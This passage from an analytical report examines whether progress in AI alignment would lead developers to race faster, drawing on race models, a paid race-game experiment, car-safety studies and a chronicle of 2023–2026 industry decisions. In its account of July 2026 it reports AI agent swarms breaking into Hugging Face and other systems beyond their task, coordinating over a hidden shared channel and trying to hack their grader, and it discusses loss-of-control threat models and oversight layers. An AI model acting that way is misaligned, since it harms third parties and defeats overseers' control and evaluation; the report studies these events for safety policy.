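In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face no danger as long as they stay on the threshold, but once they leave it for good, disaster eventually happens. A small change in the hazard can therefore switch them from complete safety to a race that ends in disaster. In Gan's model, every speed carries some risk, so when the danger falls, laboratories move gradually to a faster and somewhat riskier speed. The model also leaves out any danger after takeoff ends, on the assumption that an AI still under control by then could help align its successors.

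The two models also treat cooperation differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can respond if one stops cooperating, so they can all hold back without an authority to enforce it. Safety research can end that restraint by making the race less frightening. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a single speed for the whole takeoff and cannot change it in response to its rivals. The laboratories are already racing at the start, so safety research can only make the race somewhat faster.

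Faster safety work raises speed in both models, but for different reasons. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets firms that are pacing advance faster while remaining safe. In Gan's, it means that another month of waiting removes less danger, so the laboratories become less patient. Neither response raises the total risk in the cases worked out here. Lowering the danger of unsafe AI, however, can backfire, but only if companies were holding back together beforehand.

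Most of the disagreement therefore depends on whether companies are holding each other back because they fear a disaster. If they are, Fudenberg and Koh's warning about partial solutions deserves attention. If they are already racing hard, Gan's model is closer to their situation, and better safety research would help even after they speed up.

### Misuse, war and the winner's power

Neither model separates misuse from loss of control. Gan interprets the danger in his model as misalignment, while Fudenberg and Koh leave the cause of the disaster open. A simple extension of Fudenberg and Koh's example shows why the distinction matters for intent alignment. Suppose that loss of control accounts for two-thirds of a hazard of 1.2 and misuse for the rest. Without intent alignment, the firms stay on the threshold and face neither danger. Perfect intent alignment would remove 0.8 of the hazard and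 leave 0.4, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. The firms would then stop pacing and race, with a 33% chance of disaster by time 1, all of it from misuse.

This result holds only if misuse is large enough to matter but too small to hold the firms back by itself. If misuse accounted for 0.6 of the hazard, pacing would still be possible after alignment had removed the rest. If it accounted for 0.01, the firms would race but face only a 1% chance of disaster by time 1.

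Both models also leave out war. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closer to including it. It models two countries that agree to pause AI development but could secretly restart. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each month a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months, or about 25 if both continue safety research and verify that they are doing so. The research supports restraint by making cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. But the disaster in this model is still a failure of AI or a loss of control over it, not a war that one government starts with AI that obeys it.

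In both models, the winner also has limited power over the losers. In Gan's model, a laboratory that loses the prize keeps *B*, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that falls behind earns less but can continue developing. Reliable control could change this by letting the winner use its AI to weaken its rivals. That would raise α in Fudenberg and Koh's model if each firm then gained more from its own progress. Raising α from 2 to 3 would move the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 1 and 1.5, so a hazard of 1.2 would no longer guarantee pacing.

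If the main effect were instead to make each firm lose more from its rival's progress, β would rise and pacing would become easier, because a race would be worth less to both firms. With α still at 2 and β at 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and firms could pace even at a hazard of 0.4. Neither change covers the case where the loser can never recover, because a firm that falls behind in this model stays in business unless there is a disaster.

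## Whether people take more risk when a danger shrinks

The race models assume how competitors weigh danger against speed and calculate how much faster they would go if the danger fell. Experiments and accident records can show how people actually respond. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race game at different levels of danger. Researchers have also studied for decades whether safer cars lead to riskier driving.

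### A race game played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each player ran a company in a technological race against one other player. In every round, each player simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half.

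Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But most of the money was in the prize of 100 points, worth £2, which went to whoever was ahead at the end or was split if players tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

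A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

At a maximum of 90%, two players who were always safe would earn an average of 59 points each, and two who were always unsafe would earn about 7 each. But a safe player facing a rival who was always unsafe would certainly lose the prize and earn about 5. If players could not change their choice during the game, a player facing an unsafe rival would therefore earn more by also being unsafe at any maximum below about 92%.

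### What changed the players' choices

Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The 10% version was added later. The eight-point difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the analysis of later rounds that adjusts for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The versions also ran at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

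The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high. For example, a player with a 45% chance of choosing it after a safe move by the rival would have a 66% chance after an unsafe one. In a separate analysis that allowed some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

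The evidence that being ahead or behind affects risk-taking is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when players' first moves were excluded. If a player's own last move had been unsafe, a bigger lead made another unsafe move slightly more likely. In the same analysis, raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a sixth, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. One step of lead therefore had about as much effect as a ninefold increase in the maximum risk, but neither estimate is precise.

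Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position and of the rival's moves only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating these effects as causal. Players always had a rival, so the game can't show how much more careful they would have been without one.

The experiment only weakly supports premise 2 of the restraint argument, that fear slows competitors. Players took somewhat fewer risks when the danger was high, but they still chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when they could lose almost everything by doing so.

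If danger restrains players only weakly, reducing it also has less effect on how careful they are. Suppose a safety discovery cut the maximum risk from 90% to 10%. For a winner who was unsafe as often as the average player, the chance of a setback would fall from about 51% to 6.4%. It would have fallen to 5.6% if players had stayed as careful as before, so their extra risk-taking would cancel less than 2% of the reduction, compared with 26–34% in Gan's model. However, players in the game could move at most one and a half steps a round, and real developers may have more room to speed up.

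### A danger that falls on one player

In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and anyone who lost the race was safe. Loss of control over a very capable AI would harm everyone, including a company that had slowed down. As in the models of a shared disaster, a company would therefore have less reason than the players did to slow down alone. But companies could agree to slow down together, which the players could not do.

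The stakes were also tiny, and someone who gambles with £2 may be much more careful with their own life. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a rival than about how much they would fear a catastrophe.

### Peltzman's claim about safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit new safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and energy-absorbing steering columns among them. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and found no difference from the actual rate. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that the regulation "has not affected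 the highway death rate".

Peltzman's explanation was that drivers had cancelled out the entire safety gain by taking more risks. Crashes had become less deadly for the people inside the car, but there were more of them, and more pedestrians died.

Other economists soon got different answers. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some increase in risky driving, but far too little to cancel the benefit of the safety devices. Garbacz (1985) used richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no increase in risky driving. Chirinko and Harper (1993) concluded in *Buckle up or slow down* that the effect was important after all, though they could not estimate it precisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) point out that most of the tests that found riskier driving used aggregate data.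 Such data make it hard to separate the effect of safer cars from everything else that changed in the same years.

Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). He said his critics accepted that people respond to safeguards but disagreed with him about how much.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the car is easier to steer and usually stops sooner. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) cites a prediction that fitting them to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10–15% if drivers behaved as before.

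*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a test of this on taxi drivers in Munich. Researchers assigned drivers at random to taxis with or without the new brakes, so that careful drivers could not all choose the safer cars. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, and data on driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

According to Evans, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, but the same number overall. Their drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice, enough to offset the reduction in crashes. But the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced the total harm, though by less than engineers had expected.

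NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reported a similar pattern in American crash records, where an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes. Risk compensation may not be the only cause, because some drivers might have used the brakes badly. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes, even those who knew how the system worked. One explanation it considered was that younger men might be better able to press the pedal hard enough.

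### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts allow a cleaner test because they protect only the people in the car. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) examines this using data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997, when almost every state introduced a belt law.

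Cohen and Einav found that increases in seat belt use caused by new laws cut deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among anyone else. They measured only these changes because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which makes a simple comparison between places misleading. In the raw data, places with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, which looks like risk compensation.

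In one version of the calculation, extra deaths outside cars cancelled about 13% of the lives saved inside them, while in the other, deaths outside cars fell slightly. Neither result is reliably different from zero, but the margins of error are wide enough that extra deaths outside cars could have cancelled roughly 20% to 40% of the lives saved.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. The gap could exist without drivers becoming more careless when they wear belts, because cautious people are more likely to obey a new belt law and probably have fewer crashes in which a belt would protect them.

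*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5–9%, and most of the paper's tests again found no effect on deaths outside cars. A few found more of these deaths, mainly when states tightened an existing law and the calculation gave populous states more weight.

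Britain had a similar argument before it made seat belts compulsory. Pfafferott's *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* recounts how a campaigner warned that protected drivers would endanger pedestrians and cyclists, and how Parliament demanded a scientific study. Two years later, the study found that this had not happened.

### When drivers give the gain back

Psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis* predicts that people always return to the level of risk they are willing to accept. The evidence does not support anything so uniform. Evans compared many safeguards with the formula

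actual gain = (1 + *f*) × expected gain,

where the expected gain assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. If *f* is 0, people keep the whole gain. If it is −1, they lose all of it, and below −1 the safeguard does harm.

| Change | Share of the expected gain lost |
|---|---|
| Side-door beams that most drivers don't know about | Almost none |
| Seat-belt laws | Between a 10% loss and a 20% extra gain |
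| Faster acceleration when crossing traffic | About 74% |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | All, by number of crashes; part, by harm |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | More than all |

The acceleration figure comes from an experiment on private roads, where drivers decided how late they could cross in front of an oncoming car. A more powerful car gave them an extra half-second of safety, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by crossing later.

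Pfafferott summarises an international review of when drivers adapt to a safeguard. They have to notice it, and they adapt more if they can feel its effect immediately, if it lets them do something new, such as taking a bend faster, and if they have a reason to do it. Drivers notice a seat belt, but it doesn't help them arrive sooner, whereas better brakes do if drivers use them to go faster.

Racing drivers have the strongest reason to go faster. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

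Drivers also differ from one another. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* linked safety systems to more speeding tickets in Israeli police records, but mainly among drivers who also had parking tickets and so seemed prone to breaking rules. If AI developers differ in the same way, one reckless company could take most of the extra risk while the industry's average hardly changed.

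### What this means for AI developers

Unlike a driver, a company or a government makes decisions through committees and budgets, over months, and the people who decide may not bear the danger. The conditions for risk compensation can still help to sort safety methods, because they concern what a safeguard makes possible and who gains from it.

Intent alignment meets most of these conditions. Developers would notice in daily use if a method made AI agents reliably obedient. They could then do things they now avoid, such as leaving an agent to run a company's computers overnight without supervision, and competition would reward them for doing so. In these respects, intent alignment is more like better brakes than a seat belt. A tested plan for shutting down an escaped AI would be more like a seat belt, because it helps only after something has gone wrong and does little to make a product better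 or faster.

The comparison between drivers and AI developers is weakest on feedback. A driver feels within a second whether the brakes grip, but a developer may get no sign of how close it came to losing control of its AI. It could therefore speed up because ordinary tasks went well, even if its alignment method would fail in the rare cases that matter most.

A safety measure can do harm if it makes people feel safer than they are. Over five years, cars hit pedestrians about twice as often, per person crossing, at 400 painted crossings as at 400 unpainted ones. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel safe although drivers were no more careful. An alignment method that reassured developers without working would give them the same false confidence.

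## What AI companies did when they feared losing control, 2023 to 2026

AI companies' own decisions are more direct evidence of how they would behave than a game played for £2 or a fleet of taxis. Several times since 2023, a company or the US government has delayed or withheld a model, usually giving a reason. If fear of losing control slows developers, as premise 2 of the restraint argument claims, it should appear among those reasons, and the delays should be long enough to matter.

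A developer might hold a model back because it fears losing control of the model, because customers or thieves could misuse it, because a government ordered the delay, or because a release would hurt the business. Before ChatGPT came out, Google was cautious about releasing its chatbot LaMDA mostly for business reasons. Solving intent alignment would directly remove only the fear of losing control.

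### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They worried about losing control of civilisation, but also about propaganda and lost jobs.

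No leading laboratory agreed to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but it kept extending GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

AI companies were still developing their next models during those six months, but nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4, so someone who counted only releases might have thought the industry had complied. The same delay between training and release makes it hard to judge what happened in late 2026.

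In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023. He says the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" In his view, that year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious degree, so experiments on them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He compares such work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

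By this account, a developer slows down if it is afraid and expects to use the time well. Similarly, Gan's laboratories wait only if another month of safety research removes enough danger. Progress in alignment could therefore strengthen the case for slowing down at first, by giving researchers more to do with the time, but would weaken it once little danger was left.

### Promises to pause

Companies promised to stop under certain conditions. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a document in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of the safety measures it had set for them.

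OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a plan to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including the model's ability to act autonomously. It would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards were applied, and would stop developing any that it could not bring below critical. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 was looser. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions.

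All three companies later made these promises depend on what their rivals did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise with one to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

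None of the three had announced a pause in training under its original promise. The companies may fear losing control but fear falling behind more. That would put them in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back only if it expects the other to. A less charitable reading is that the promises did not restrict the companies while models were weak, and the companies withdrew them when they might have had to keep them. On either reading, fear of losing control was not enough to make a company keep a promise it had made alone.

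### Models withheld in the spring and summer of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its ability to hack. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

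Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because it was worried about misuse. Making the model more obedient to its users would not have made it safer to release, because attackers want a model that follows their instructions. The restriction also did little to slow development. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

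Three days after that, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

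The government's motive is harder to establish than Anthropic's. Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, which suggests that officials cared about who would use the models, but they may also have feared losing control. Whatever the motive, the June episode counts against premise 4, that nothing else slows competitors as much as their own fear. The government took two leading models off the market within days of their launch, after Anthropic had judged them ready. Amodei wanted more government involvement, though not necessarily of this kind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay on regulation from the same month, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

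### The July statement and the escaped agents

A total of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao), and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also backed the statement as companies, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number of signatories later rose to 1,171.

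The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needed them, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

They also explained why they were not already slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In these statements, people inside the companies, some of them very senior, say that they are afraid and are carrying on. The statements support premise 1 and count against the simplest version of premise 2, in which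 a frightened company slows down regardless of its rivals.

News of an actual loss of control then entered the debate. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it detected this only after the attack.

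In Amodei's account of the incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. The swarm also tried to hack the program that was grading it. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Other companies had similar but less severe cases. Meta disclosed a testing incident in August. By the end of September, according to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without authorisation.

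These incidents bear on Wei Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported in late September that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before the hacking started, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. If so, staff could already see the problem, but it did not affect their leaders' decisions. After the attack, the head of a rival company cited the problem as one of the main reasons for wanting to slow down. Dai's critics are right that warnings alone often change little. The attack suggests that a problem can start to influence leaders once it has caused visible trouble.

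### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, he wrote, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He thought this *recursive self-improvement*, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

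The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

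Both reasons concern loss of control. Amodei also lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers of AI, but he doesn't say they changed his mind. The essay is therefore strong evidence for premise 1, since Amodei is one of the people who set budgets and release dates.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
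2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, but he did not propose halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. For the international step, he thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement much harder. He argued that a country would give up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", as ABC News' *AI rivals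 found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports.

As *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) points out, Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step of the plan, outside evaluation. The steps that would directly slow development depended on others agreeing. Having outside evaluators does not in itself slow a company, but it makes it possible for rivals to trust one another's promises to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's firms lack that trust when they can't see each other's progress.

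### The rivals' answers and the critics

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, backed the call. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use, disagreed.

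OpenAI also said that it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This might relieve some pressure from investors, but it does not delay any model. According to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

Many critics suspected the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he noted that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay going public. He also objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective because governments can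 impose serious penalties on banks.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in Amodei's title "functions like a moat". A leading company can gain from a general slowdown, because a rival that agrees to it has less chance of catching up.

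This objection is a good reason to want rules with penalties and to keep the leading companies from writing them alone. It is weaker evidence that the fear is insincere. Amodei had signed the July statement beside scientists from competing companies, and some of the laboratories that endorsed his essay were behind in the race. But his plan also left Anthropic free to keep its lead, so he could be both sincere and self-interested. Concessions that a company makes without any promise from its rivals are better evidence of sincerity.

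### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
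2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Concern about losing control clearly influenced the text, since the passage on unintended hacking followed the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. But the accord does not limit the speed of development, as the second step of Amodei's plan would have, and it imposes no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

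Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as a sign that the companies had accepted responsibility. Huang signed it despite having opposed Amodei's call to slow down, perhaps because signing did not require him to support a slower pace. On the same day, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant.

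In Gan's model, the companies continue at the same speed under the accord, but the fourth layer might slow them a little. A board committee that receives a bad report is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, which takes time. The delay would depend on whether the company kept training stronger models during the repairs.

### What Anthropic did in November

Eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei announced some restraints that did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to secure its *weights* (the numbers that store what a model has learned, which a thief could copy) and to improve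 the model's alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though researchers can still use it for safety and security work. The wait is meant to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor.

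Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better *misuse classifiers*, programs that detect dangerous requests, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei called these measures experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

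The training delay and the waiting period are the best evidence so far that fear of losing control slows a developer. Alignment was one of the two main reasons for the delay, and recursive self-improvement was the reason for the waiting period. Amodei argued that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to regard the delay as ruinous. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. The shares had dipped below their initial offering price the week before, so the rise may partly reflect a wider recovery.

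Amodei wanted the law to go much further than his own company did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles, including compulsory testing and a legal speed limit. Its waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. The Straits Times attributed the gap between those figures and Anthropic's 14 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

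Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a 14-day wait almost laughable. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from permanently losing control of its AI. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then postpone the disaster by 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. Häggström is among the writers who think the leading companies should stop and raise the alarm whether or not their rivals follow.

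His figure overstates how much the waiting period slows Anthropic, since the company can continue capability research during the 14 days with its people and older models. METR found that AI help made the company's models improve nearly twice as fast. Even if Anthropic had no AI help for those 14 days, it would lose only about a week of progress at its usual rate. If the next models sped up research tenfold, it could lose nearly 13 days. The waiting period therefore delays a company more as recursive self-improvement becomes stronger, but never by more than the length of the wait.

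### Whether anything slowed

Anthropic's releases did not become less frequent after September. It released Fable 5 in June, and Vonk used Fable 5.1 to write his post on 12 September. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November.

Progress didn't visibly slow either. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into a single scale, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That was ahead of the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. A week later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

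These figures are what one would expect if the September promises had changed nothing, but they don't prove it. The companies may have done much of the training for their autumn models before September, and a decision to delay pretraining in November affects a model that will appear in 2027. If AI was already speeding up, as Amodei believed, a company could also have moved more slowly than it otherwise would have and still beaten the old trend.

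The delay may not be visible in the index even after the delayed model is released. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, less than a third of the gap between Fable 5.2 and the previous record. The embedded evaluators would give outsiders better evidence, because they can see when a company starts training and what it does with its newest model before release.

### What would change if AI obeyed perfectly

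The table sorts the main episodes by the reason the company gave, or by the government's intervention where that was decisive.

| Date | What someone held back | For how long | Reason | If AI obeyed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Nothing, despite the open letter | – | – | – |
| April 2026 | Public access to Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until a similar model came out | Misuse | Much of the reason remains |
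| June 2026 | Anthropic's two most advanced models | 19 days | Government order | The government could still order it |
| June 2026 | Wide release of GPT-5.6 | An initial period | Government request | The government could still request it |
| November 2026 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Theft and loss of control | The risk of theft remains |
| November 2026 | Use of new Anthropic models to improve later ones | 14 days for each model | Loss of control | The main reason disappears |
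| November 2026 | General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Misuse | Some of the reason remains |

No company gave a commercial reason for holding a model back. A company would have little reason to admit that it had delayed a model for profit, so the lack of such admissions doesn't prove that none did. Commercial pressure is easier to see in the promises that companies weakened and in the difference between 14 days and 60 days.

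Better intent alignment could shorten some delays that are meant to prevent misuse rather than loss of control. Anthropic needs classifiers partly because its models don't always refuse dangerous requests when the company wants them to. If a model followed the company's instructions perfectly, the classifiers would have less to catch, and Anthropic might release it sooner. But even a perfectly obedient model can't always tell whether someone who asks about a flaw in a hospital's network wants to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic would also still need to secure the model's weights, because a thief who copied them would become the model's operator.

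The restraints motivated by fear of losing control are small, and simple arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on their effect. If Anthropic trained four models in a year that advanced the frontier, the waiting periods would total 56 days. At METR's estimate of the benefit from AI help, they would delay progress by at most about 28 days. Adding the whole six-week training delay brings the total to ten weeks. If perfect obedience removed both restraints, Anthropic would do in 42 weeks what now takes it 52, making it a little less than a quarter faster. By comparison, in the example at the start of this report, where misuse caused part of the danger, developers had to go almost three times as fast before the extra speed cancelled the benefit of alignment.

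That estimate covers only one company's restraint at the end of 2026. Fear might slow development much more later, especially if governments adopt the speed limits Amodei wants. If those limits provided the extra year or two he hopes for, solving alignment could end a much larger slowdown. Amodei wants the time mainly so that safety work can catch up, so ending the slowdown would be reasonable if the solution worked. It would be dangerous if the solution was only partial, or if the slower pace had also been giving people time to prepare for misuse. He also wants time for public debate about how society should use AI, which solving alignment would not speed up.

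## Loss of control in the talks between the United States and China

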